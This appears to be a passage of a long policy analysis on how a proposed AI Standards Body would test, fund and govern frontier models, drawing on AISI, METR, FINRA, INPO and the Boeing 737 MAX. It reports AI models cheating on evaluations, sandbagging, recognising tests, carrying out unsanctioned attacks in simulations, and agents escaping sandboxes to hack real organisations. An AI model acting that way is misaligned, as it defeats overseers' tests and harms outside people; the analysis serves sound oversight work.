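AISI depends on the labs' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but warn that its access is under threat. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. CAISI's agreements are also voluntary, although since June American labs have had more reason to stay on good terms with their own government than with Britain's.

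Outside testers usually get access to a model by sending prompts to a copy on the lab's servers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, describes how this worked for an Anthropic model in September 2025. AISI received an early snapshot (a copy saved during development) and tested it for misaligned behaviour such as self-preservation. Outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, which the company tried to reproduce and compared with its own results for the snapshots and the final version.

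A body with the power to fail a model would itself have to confirm that the version on sale was the one it had tested, for example by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the parameters. It would also have to check the classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs, since a lab can loosen those without changing the model.

Testers learn more if they can also read the model's activations or use a version without safeguards. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that developers gave government testers "deep system access" in 2025. But each extra form of access adds a way for the model or the lab's secrets to leak. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts to draw up a matrix of access types and their risks. The Standards Body would have to turn such analysis into standard terms, so that testers did not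 spend the first week of each review negotiating with the lab.

A 30-day review would have only enough time for one round of testing, about a week of repairs and one retest, even with separate teams working on cyber, biology and deception at the same time. This estimate is based on METR's time-horizon evaluation, which alone takes at least one to two weeks. METR's staff connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and adjust the setup on a small set of practice tasks. They then start about 1,000 runs on a separate set of tasks. The runs should take a day, but often the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty. Afterwards, several people review the runs in which the model may have cheated.

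### Looking for dangerous abilities

Cyber tests are the most developed. AISI uses "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text, and simulated networks, in which it must carry out a long, multi-step attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks.

Biological tests are less direct, because nobody can responsibly ask a model to help make a pathogen and then check whether the pathogen works. Instead, testers ask the model expert questions, give it harmless tasks that need similar skills, or compare how well novices do laboratory work with and without it. A trial with novices gives the most realistic evidence but can easily take longer than 30 days, so the Standards Body would have to rely mostly on the quicker methods. Hassabis would bring in federal agencies and the US National Labs, which already have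 staff cleared to work on weapons.

To test for deception, evaluators put a model in a simulated job and watch whether it stays within its instructions. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The result is useful for comparing models, but the rate in a simulation is not an estimate of how often the model would do this at work, because the testers choose how much temptation to include.

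Cheating complicates all these tests. AISI found it in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Metavert reports that on METR tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes. When a model cheats, the automatic score overstates what it can do, and the cheating is itself a warning about how it behaves. Someone has to read the transcripts to tell capability from cheating, but agents produce them far faster than people can read them. AISI has released software to help with the reading.

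The tests can also do harm. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations, agents went outside their task and took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them internet access because an attacker would have it. It disclosed the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A Standards Body running many more such tests against a deadline would need this kind of security from its first day. But limiting internet access makes the tests less realistic, so a model may look less capable than it would be with an attacker's tools.

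### Setting a pass mark

A higher score on a test of hacking ability means a more dangerous model, so a lab that wants quick approval has no reason to help testers get the best performance out of its model. The model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tried ten methods of detecting this. The Standards Body would need its own specialists to bring out a model's full ability, and could not simply accept the lab's scores.

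Companies set most of the existing thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies. All the policies in METR's original 2024 study set thresholds for capabilities such as helping to develop biological weapons or automating AI research. AISI does not pass or fail models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules, starting with the lack of any definition of acceptable harm.

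A usable pass mark would have to account for both a model's ability and its safeguards. A model that gave a would-be attacker no significant help could pass with weak safeguards or none, but a more capable model should pass only if its safeguards survived a serious attack. For an open-weight model, the testers should ignore the safeguards almost entirely, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. The hardest part is deciding how much help is "significant" and how long safeguards must withstand attack. Those are judgments about acceptable risk, which the Commons committee says should be made by a government that answers to Parliament.

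### Fixing what the testers find

Repairing vulnerabilities is the part of the procedure that works best today. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes specialists who look for vulnerabilities and help the labs strengthen their safeguards, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of the collaboration. But new attacks can still get past repaired safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

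Once a test can block a sale, labs will want to resubmit models that fail. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If its maker submits it five times with trivial changes, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The Standards Body would therefore have to count attempts, use new questions each time, and demand stronger evidence after a failure.

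Hassabis does not say how labs would learn of flaws found after release or how quickly they would have to fix them. AISI has explored borrowing the disclosure system used in cybersecurity, where people who find a flaw report it privately and the maker gets time to fix it before the details become public. An equivalent for AI would need a place to send reports, the severity scale that was missing in the Fable 5 dispute, and a deadline for fixing flaws at each level.

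### Secret tests and quarterly renewal

A test stops measuring ability once developers can train on it. They may do so accidentally, when the questions appear in text collected from the internet, or deliberately, by training the model on similar questions until its score improves. The model then does better on the test than on other tasks, which is called overfitting. A model overfitted to a safety test may refuse the exact requests in the test but still answer similar ones. Hassabis proposes writing the tests in consultation with the labs at first, and later having the Standards Body develop held-out tests without the labs.

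It is hard to keep a test secret when the model runs on the lab's own computers, because the lab can record every question. METR will run its private tasks only with a provider that does not retain the data, and Anthropic says it gives outside evaluators a setting that prevents retention. Fixing a fault also reveals test questions, because the lab has to know what prompted the fault. Testers could keep two matched sets of questions, show the lab the model's failures on one set, and use the other to check the repair.

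The tests need to be renewed because models outgrow them. Metavert puts METR's current doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete at about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158.

| Period | Growth at 129 days | Range for 104–158 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review | 17% | 14–22% |
| One quarter (91 days) | 63% | 49–83% |
| One year | about 7 times | 5–11 times |

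The 17% figure describes how far the frontier, and so competitors, might advance while a finished model waits for approval. It is small enough that a 30-day review would rarely make a model obsolete before launch. The quarterly figure matters more for the tests, because METR's tasks give reliable measurements only up to about 16 hours. If the best model had a horizon of 10 hours when the Standards Body adopted a similar set, the frontier would reach 16 hours in about 87 days, just before the next quarterly update. With annual updates, the tests could not reliably measure the best models for most of the year.

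Renewing the tests every quarter would take a lot of expert time, though. A new set of 30 tasks that each take a professional 40 hours would require 3,600 hours of expert work if three people attempted each task to measure its difficulty. That is about two years of one person's time, every quarter, for a single type of test. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 set and estimated the rest. Tests of harmful requests take less work to renew because they don't need human times for comparison.

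### What a clean result means

After n trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A model that refuses 10,000 dangerous requests in a row might still fail 3 times in 10,000 uses. At a hundred million uses a day, that would be up to 30,000 failures.

This figure assumes that every use resembles the test. If only one use in a thousand is a dangerous request, there would be 100,000 such requests a day, and the test result would be consistent with anywhere from zero to about 30 harmful answers. To lower the upper limit to one a day, testers would need 300,000 trials without a harmful answer.

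The trials must also be independent, and safety prompts often are not. Say the 10,000 requests consist of 100 basic ideas, each reworded 100 times. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each idea, and ρ measures how similarly the model treats them, from 0 (no more alike than unrelated requests) to 1 (identically). If ρ is 0.5, the 10,000 requests are worth about 200 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.03% to about 1.5%, or from 30 harmful answers a day to roughly 1,500.

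Attackers make the problem worse because they can keep trying. If each attempt has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. After a success, they can publish the method.

A pass would show that one version of a model, with a particular set of tools and computing budget, stayed within the limits on the Standards Body's tests at the time. Testing would catch careless mistakes, show buyers that someone other than the seller had looked, and rule out failures that are common under test conditions. A pass would not show that the model is free of rare faults, behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, or will stay within the limits once people have changed it.

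### Models that recognise tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell a test from real use by giving them transcripts of both and asking which were which. Shown one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Those models are now well over a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for the frontier models of late 2026, which is a serious omission for any plan that depends on testing them.

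There is newer evidence that test environments contain clues that reveal what they are. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent called OpenClaw, running in a sandbox on its research platform, had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. The experiment tested what an agent could find out, not how often models look for such clues on their own or whether they would act differently after finding them.

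Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of n test requests and always refuses those. Only the other n(1 − r) requests provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. If r is 90%, 10,000 requests without a failure provide no more evidence than 1,000 would if the model recognised none of them, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. Testers cannot correct for this because they do not know r.

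To check whether a model behaves differently when tested, testers can change one feature of a scenario at a time, a method researchers call ablation. If the model behaves worse once a scenario looks less like a test, its earlier good behaviour was probably a response to being tested. According to the Future of Life Institute, AISI used ablations on the Anthropic snapshot in 2025, when it was also testing for evaluation awareness. The Standards Body could make ablation part of every review and publish the difference in behaviour along with the result. It could also compare test behaviour with anonymised records of real use, but only after release, when a dangerous model might already have done harm.

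### Tools and training added later

An AI model that fails a task in testing can sometimes complete it later with a better scaffold (the software built around the model), a larger computing budget, or fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small set of examples. Developers improve all three for months after a launch, and customers make changes that the developer never sees.

Fine-tuning can also undo a safeguard. Developers sometimes remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI assessed this method for open-weight models that work with proteins. It found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable after fine-tuning. A test of the model as released would have shown the safeguard working, even though a later user could undo it.

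The best defence is to test each model with more computing power and better tools than customers will have at launch, and to fine-tune it for dangerous tasks before anyone else does. A pass should also expire when the lab makes a large change to the model. Labs make small changes too often for the Standards Body to review them all, and Hassabis does not say which changes would count as large.

### Use before release

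The review would come late, because companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before offering them to customers. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. If a 30-day review had ended on the day of the announcement, staff would already have had the model for at least 12 days when the review began.

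By the time a model is tested for release, it may already have caused damage. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, after communicating and collaborating with one another. A test of a single agent could also have missed this behavior. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written about the risks with researchers from the leading labs, say companies have often not deployed safeguards on internal models.

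AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, says that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, especially now that risks emerge earlier, during development. AISI's other work that year includes examples. It had to rebuild the security around its own cyber tests, and it found that fine-tuning might undo the effects of data filtering. AISI wants to develop better practices with the labs and other governments, and thinks these could later inform formal technical standards. It is not trying to make the practices compulsory, so a lab could ignore them.

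*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes putting independent assessors inside the labs. They would have roughly an employee's access, including to internal systems, staff and documents. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter on how the lab monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned. This would cover the weeks that a review before release misses and make the assessors familiar with the lab's methods, though working beside the lab's staff every day may make it harder for them to criticise those staff. Hassabis's procedure doesn't include embedded assessors, but the Standards Body could add them without changing its release test if the labs agreed to let them in.

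### Open weights and visible reasoning

An open-weight model cannot be recalled once released, so a mistake in testing it is permanent. The Commons committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap. The time to prepare for such releases is also shrinking. AISI estimates that open models match the cyber skills of closed ones after four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Testers who find a dangerous ability in a closed model thus have perhaps half a year before an open model has it too. The finding may be more useful as a warning to people who defend computer networks than as a reason to delay the closed model.

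Hassabis also wants the tests to ensure that models produce human-readable text so that people can follow their reasoning. Readability is easy to check, but a model can write clear sentences that leave out what determined its answer. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the more demanding idea of monitorability, which is how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The Standards Body could measure this by giving a monitor examples of known misbehaviour and counting how many it catches. Because visible reasoning is becoming less informative, a model might pass such a test and its successor fail it, even if the successor behaved no worse. The Standards Body would then have to decide whether to fail a model solely for being hard to monitor.

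### Checking the testers

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to designate federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors of the evaluation standards, to provide a check on the government's evidence. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. They also have secure facilities and experience with the agencies involved. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

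An extra review would use up some of the 30 days, which the Federation considers manageable. The centres would be independent of the labs but less independent of the government, because the National Security Agency, whose judgments they would check, is part of the Defense Department. They would still be better than having no outside experts.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models, based on what each organisation does. Companies could then see why they had been left out. They could not do so when Lutnick chose the first users of Mythos 5 after the June shutdown. But neither proposal would show how often the tests miss a danger. To measure that, someone would have to give the testers models with known dangerous abilities, without telling them what those abilities were, and publish how many they found.

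## Who would pay, who would govern, and independence from the AI companies

A body that tests frontier models needs a lot of computing power, and it needs researchers whom the labs also want to hire. The Straits Times quotes Hassabis as writing that the funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry" to pay for both. The companies would then be funding tests that they want their own models to pass.

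### What the money has to buy

Computing is the easier cost to estimate. OpenAI's automated attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards took more than 700,000 hours of processor time. At $3 an hour, a plausible price for renting a high-end AI chip, that comes to about $2.1 million. CAISI would spend a fifth of its annual budget repeating that one kind of test on one model. Labs can offer free computing, as Anthropic did when it promised the government resources for testing after the June shutdown. But a tester that depends on such offers can only run as many tests as the lab's computing allows.

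Staff are harder to get. The ordinary US federal pay scale ends just below $200,000 a year, and the leading labs pay experienced researchers several times as much, largely in shares. If each employee costs $250,000 including overheads, CAISI's $10 million would support 40 people and leave nothing for computing. AISI is better resourced, with about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to public supercomputers.

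Many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for a frontier lab. According to Kahn, the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had worked at Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. A strict ban on former lab employees would protect the watchdog's independence but leave it with far fewer experts to hire.

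FINRA operates on a different scale, with income of well over $1 billion a year and about 4,000 employees. Its member firms' payments include an annual assessment on their revenue, a charge for each registered broker and a small fee on share sales. Before FINRA's recent fee increases, the assessment rate for a large firm ranged from about 0.04% to 0.26%, depending on the band of revenue. FINRA also collects fines, but its policy is to keep them out of its ordinary operating budget so that it doesn't need to punish firms to pay its staff.

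### Fees, taxes and contributions from states

Industry fees grow with the industry and cost taxpayers nothing, which Kahn expects the White House to like. Their main weakness is that companies may be able to refuse to pay. Brokers who refused would lose the right to do business with the public, but in the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, a lab that disliked a test result could presumably stop paying.

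Funding the body from general taxation removes that threat but leaves its budget up to politicians. CAISI isn't funded by industry, and it is still small and poorly funded. A special tax would provide steadier funding. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has proposed a "token tax" on AI use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). Gates wants the tax to slow the replacement of workers and help those who lose their jobs, but a small part of the revenue could pay for testing.

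The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it licenses, but Congress sets that budget. The companies are required by law to pay and can't cut the budget themselves, although they can lobby Congress to do it.

The IAEA's member states fund its regular budget of a little over €400 million a year. Each pays an assessed share based mainly on its wealth, and the United States pays about a quarter. This means the inspectors don't rely on nuclear companies for money, but a large state can cause problems by paying late. This arrangement would suit an international forum like Altman's better than an American body, since other governments have little reason to pay for a regulator they don't help run.

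Industry funding also tends to come with deadlines. Fees from the companies it regulates supply close to half the budget of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency renegotiates the drug fees with the industry every five years and, in return, promises to review most drugs within a set time. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. The estimate is imprecise because the FDA had withdrawn few drugs, and FDA staff disputed the data. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful with a 30-day review, especially under OpenAI's plan, which would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline.

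### A levy of 0.1% of revenue

Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion. A 0.1% levy on revenue would raise about $50 million a year from OpenAI, five times CAISI's budget. That rate is within the range FINRA has charged brokers.

| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
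| Researchers and engineers | 50 people at $500,000 each, including overheads | $25.0 million |
| New test tasks | 3,600 expert hours a quarter for each of four kinds of test, at $150 an hour | $8.6 million |
| Computing | About 5.5 million processor hours at $3 an hour | $16.4 million |

The computing budget would cover seven to eight campaigns as large as OpenAI's attack on GPT-5.6, which is a reasonable number for one lab's models but small for the whole industry. Fifty researchers would have to split into teams for cyber, biology and deception while also finding time to renew the tests.

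Suppose four labs pay the levy and earn $50 billion, $40 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion a year from AI (only the first figure is real). The body would have $120 million. The largest payer would contribute 42% of that, and the two largest together 75%. If the largest left, the body would lose $50 million and have $70 million left. If salaries took $60 million, half of the original budget, only $10 million would remain for everything else. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so even a very large broker could do it much less harm by leaving.

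With a $100 million reserve, the body could replace the largest payer's money for two years. It could build the reserve by charging 0.2% for the first year and saving most of the extra. The labs could also sign contracts committing them to several years of payments whatever the test results, with a penalty for leaving early.

The definition of revenue also matters. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. If the levy applied to all of that, Google would pay over $400 million and provide most of the body's budget. If it applied only to AI revenue, Google would have to decide how much of its search advertising revenue to attribute to AI, and would have an incentive to choose a low figure. Sales through cloud partners raise a similar problem, because a lab can count either the customer's full payment or only its own share.

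A revenue levy would also charge almost nothing to a developer that gave its model away, even though the model would cost just as much to test. A fixed fee per model would cover that cost but could ruin the developer. A $5 million fee is 0.01% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, but a quarter of the revenue of a startup that earns $20 million. Charging by revenue and testing small developers' models for free is fairer, although the large labs would then pay to test their competitors' models.

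### Who picks the tester

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the inspector. Factories there had to have their pollution measured by private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected a group of factories for a different arrangement. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team repeat some of their measurements.

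Under the old terms, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. The auditors working under the new terms were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether the pooled payment, the random assignment or the repeat measurements mattered most.

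Anthropic's proposed law would have each developer hire its own evaluator, which is uncomfortably close to the old system in Gujarat. The law would let the agency penalise a developer whose evaluator had a conflict of interest, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract next year may be hard to catch. A common levy would make it possible to assign evaluators centrally.

### The brokers' record

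The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the main predecessor of FINRA, regulated brokers and also owned the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many large Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more per share, at their customers' expense.

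The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to enforce its rules against the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement, and brokerage firms paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits. The NASD had all the data it needed to find the pattern itself, but two outsiders found it because the prices were available to researchers. The SEC, a government agency, then had the power to act on their findings. A lab's internal use of its models leaves no comparable record for outsiders to study.

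FINRA, which replaced the NASD in 2007, still attracts similar complaints. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, thinks its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. OpenAI earns $5 million in about an hour, so a fine of that size would be even easier for it to ignore.

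FINRA can also be slow to use its powers. After it gained the right to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none in the first year, according to an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting that Kahn cites. SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. The consultancy advises securities litigation firms, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, and one year is a short trial. But the case is a warning about any plan that lets an industry-funded body decide when to impose a severe penalty.

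### Boeing and the regulator's missing knowledge

The FAA gets its money from Congress and from taxes on things like tickets and fuel, not from aircraft makers. It still failed to catch the fault in the Boeing 737 MAX, mainly because Boeing knew much more about the aircraft than the FAA did.

The fault was in MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. It relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. According to the company's 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, two of its technical pilots deceived the FAA group that decided what pilots needed to know, and the manuals ended up with no information about MCAS. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury later acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged.

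About 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work on the FAA's behalf, and only a few dozen FAA staff supervised them. A congressional investigation uncovered a 2016 survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees who responded said they had perceived potential "undue pressure". After the first crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash killed 157 people.

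The Standards Body would be in a similar position in its early years. Hassabis wants it to write the first tests in consultation with the labs, and it would need their help to bring out a model's full abilities. The labs would also know about late changes to a model before the testers did. The body could protect itself by repeating a random sample of each lab's tests, requiring labs to report every significant change after testing begins, and letting lab employees contact it confidentially. These safeguards need skilled staff, so independence would be of little use without the money to hire them.

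Staff who hope to work for a lab later might go easy on it, though the evidence for this is mixed. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show future employers how good they were, except for those who went to firms in Washington. An AI tester could likewise build a reputation by finding a dangerous fault, but would have less chance to do so if the results stayed secret. Publishing results and making senior staff wait before joining a lab they had tested would probably do more good than permanently banning such moves.

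### The nuclear industry's favourable case

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They fund it through dues and run it through a board made up largely of their own chief executives. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies inspects each nuclear plant and gives it a grade. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them at a meeting of chief executives, where a bad grade is embarrassing.

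Safety improved greatly over the next two decades. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, and plants produced far more electricity. INPO was only partly responsible, because government rules also became stricter and owners had strong financial reasons to keep their reactors running. INPO has also had failures. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor government inspectors had caught.

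The political scientist Joseph Rees called the nuclear companies "hostages of each other" in a 1994 book about INPO, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. Their insurer used INPO's grades to set premiums, so a bad grade cost money, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years, but it hadn't changed enough. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

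Each AI lab depends to some extent on the others' safety, since a disaster caused by one would probably bring restrictions on all. But the labs compete for the same customers and researchers, whereas most electricity companies in 1979 had local monopolies and could share advice without losing business. A lab that tells its competitors how its safeguards failed may also reveal how its model works. No insurer has comparable influence over the labs, and SAFA would have no federal agency backing it.

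### The board

Hassabis's main safeguard is a board with more independent members than industry members, and with seats for open-source developers. Historical cases suggest this would help less than one might expect. FINRA already has more public than industry members on its board, but critics still consider it too close to large brokerages. INPO has done fairly well with a board full of industry executives. A part-time board depends on what the staff tell it, and it can't do much if the largest payers threaten to leave.

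The board should appoint the chief executive, set the budget and approve changes to the pass mark, and it still needs an independent majority for those votes so that the labs don't control them. Someone also has to decide who is independent. Hassabis suggests Turing Award winners, but some of them have recently worked for AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 award for deep learning, worked for Google until 2023, and his fellow winner Yann LeCun worked for Meta until 2025. A sensible rule would exclude anyone who owns shares in a lab or has recently worked for one, and would bar the labs from choosing the independent members.

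The open-source seats address the fear of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the firms it regulates. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Aidan Gomez of Cohere sees the dispute as partly over "whose interests the rules are protecting".

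One or two open-source members could lose every vote, but they could still warn the board when a proposed rule would be impossible for a small team to follow, and make the disagreement public. FINRA reserves seats for small firms and lets those firms elect their own representatives. The Standards Body could do the same for open-source developers, so that the large labs could not fill the seats with allies. It should also publish the expected cost of each new rule for a small developer, such as one with 20 employees.

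Yoshua Bengio wants independent auditors to check whether companies have met the body's standards, according to Kahn. Someone should also audit the body itself. The SEC audited the NASD, but only after two economists had pointed out the problem.

### SAFA

The three labs' own project has not yet reached that stage. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. On 24 September, The Information reported that the labs hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by early 2027.

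According to 李, SAFA would set rules for tests, incident reports and auditors, and choose the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. The labs would so have a large say in which of their competitors came under the rules. The working group had not settled who could become a member. Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers "have not been set out". It could presumably expel a lab or publish a bad result, but the reports describe neither power.

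李 names several possible leaders: Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an investor. The candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. SAFA had not yet approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

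Barnes and Christiano are well qualified, but both would have conflicts of interest to manage. METR evaluates the labs that would fund SAFA, and Christiano has a formal role at a foundation tied to one of them. The political figures would be independent in a different way, since a former secretary of state does not need a job at a lab, but they would depend heavily on their technical staff.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on safety and industry standards. SAFA is supposed to be better able than the Forum to put standards into effect. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to respond to public worry.

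#### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after that report, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate set of promises called "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the accord has four points and concentrates on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Meta and Nvidia signed, even though their chief executives had publicly opposed the draft order for a public-private regulator.

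Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). INPO works in roughly that way, but electricity companies knew that the government could close a plant if their own efforts failed, whereas the AI accord is voluntary. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. If the board had its own staff and access to the audits, it could do some of what the SEC does in overseeing FINRA.

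#### Gates, Clegg and the labs' answer

Gates had already attacked this approach in August, when he was asked about the voluntary measures that the White House and the industry were preparing: "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented? No, thanks!" He wants compulsory reviews of any AI system that people could use to design molecules for a pandemic. In September he repeated that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough" and called on Congress to legislate, according to Geo News' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026). Gates admits that he is a flawed messenger because he ran Microsoft while it was illegally protecting a monopoly, but that experience also makes him fairly well qualified to describe what a dominant technology company does when nobody stops it.

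Compulsory rules still have to be enforced. Constantin (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI could cause a billion deaths*, points out that the European Union has required developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It had taken no reported action against any of them in the first seven weeks. That is too soon to call the law a failure, but a government body can be as reluctant to punish companies as FINRA is.

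Nick Clegg, an investor and former head of global affairs at Meta, said the labs could not "carry on marking your own homework for the next 10, 20 years". Constantin (2026), in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, reports that an interviewer had asked him about Mark Zuckerberg's objections to a body like FINRA. So Clegg was criticising leaving each lab alone more than he was criticising SAFA. He wants minimum standards of transparency, testing and accountability that apply to everybody, but does not insist on tests before release. SAFA's standards might satisfy him, but it could not apply them to a company that refused to join.

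The labs originally sought federal oversight and do not claim that self-regulation is enough. OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules as well as voluntary ones. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the labs are avoiding regulation, but it does not address Gomez's complaint that the largest companies would be writing standards that a government might later make compulsory for everyone.

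The labs could address part of that complaint before SAFA opens, without an act of Congress. They could commit by contract to five years of funding, let open-source developers elect their own board members, and have SAFA assign auditors to labs at random and pay the auditors from a common pool.

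## Legal authority to block a release or slow development

Contracts can make the labs pay for a tester, but they cannot stop a company that never signs one from releasing a model. As of December 2026, no federal law requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. In June, the government used an export law to stop the sale of Fable 5. This affected American customers only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign ones.

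### The order of 2 June

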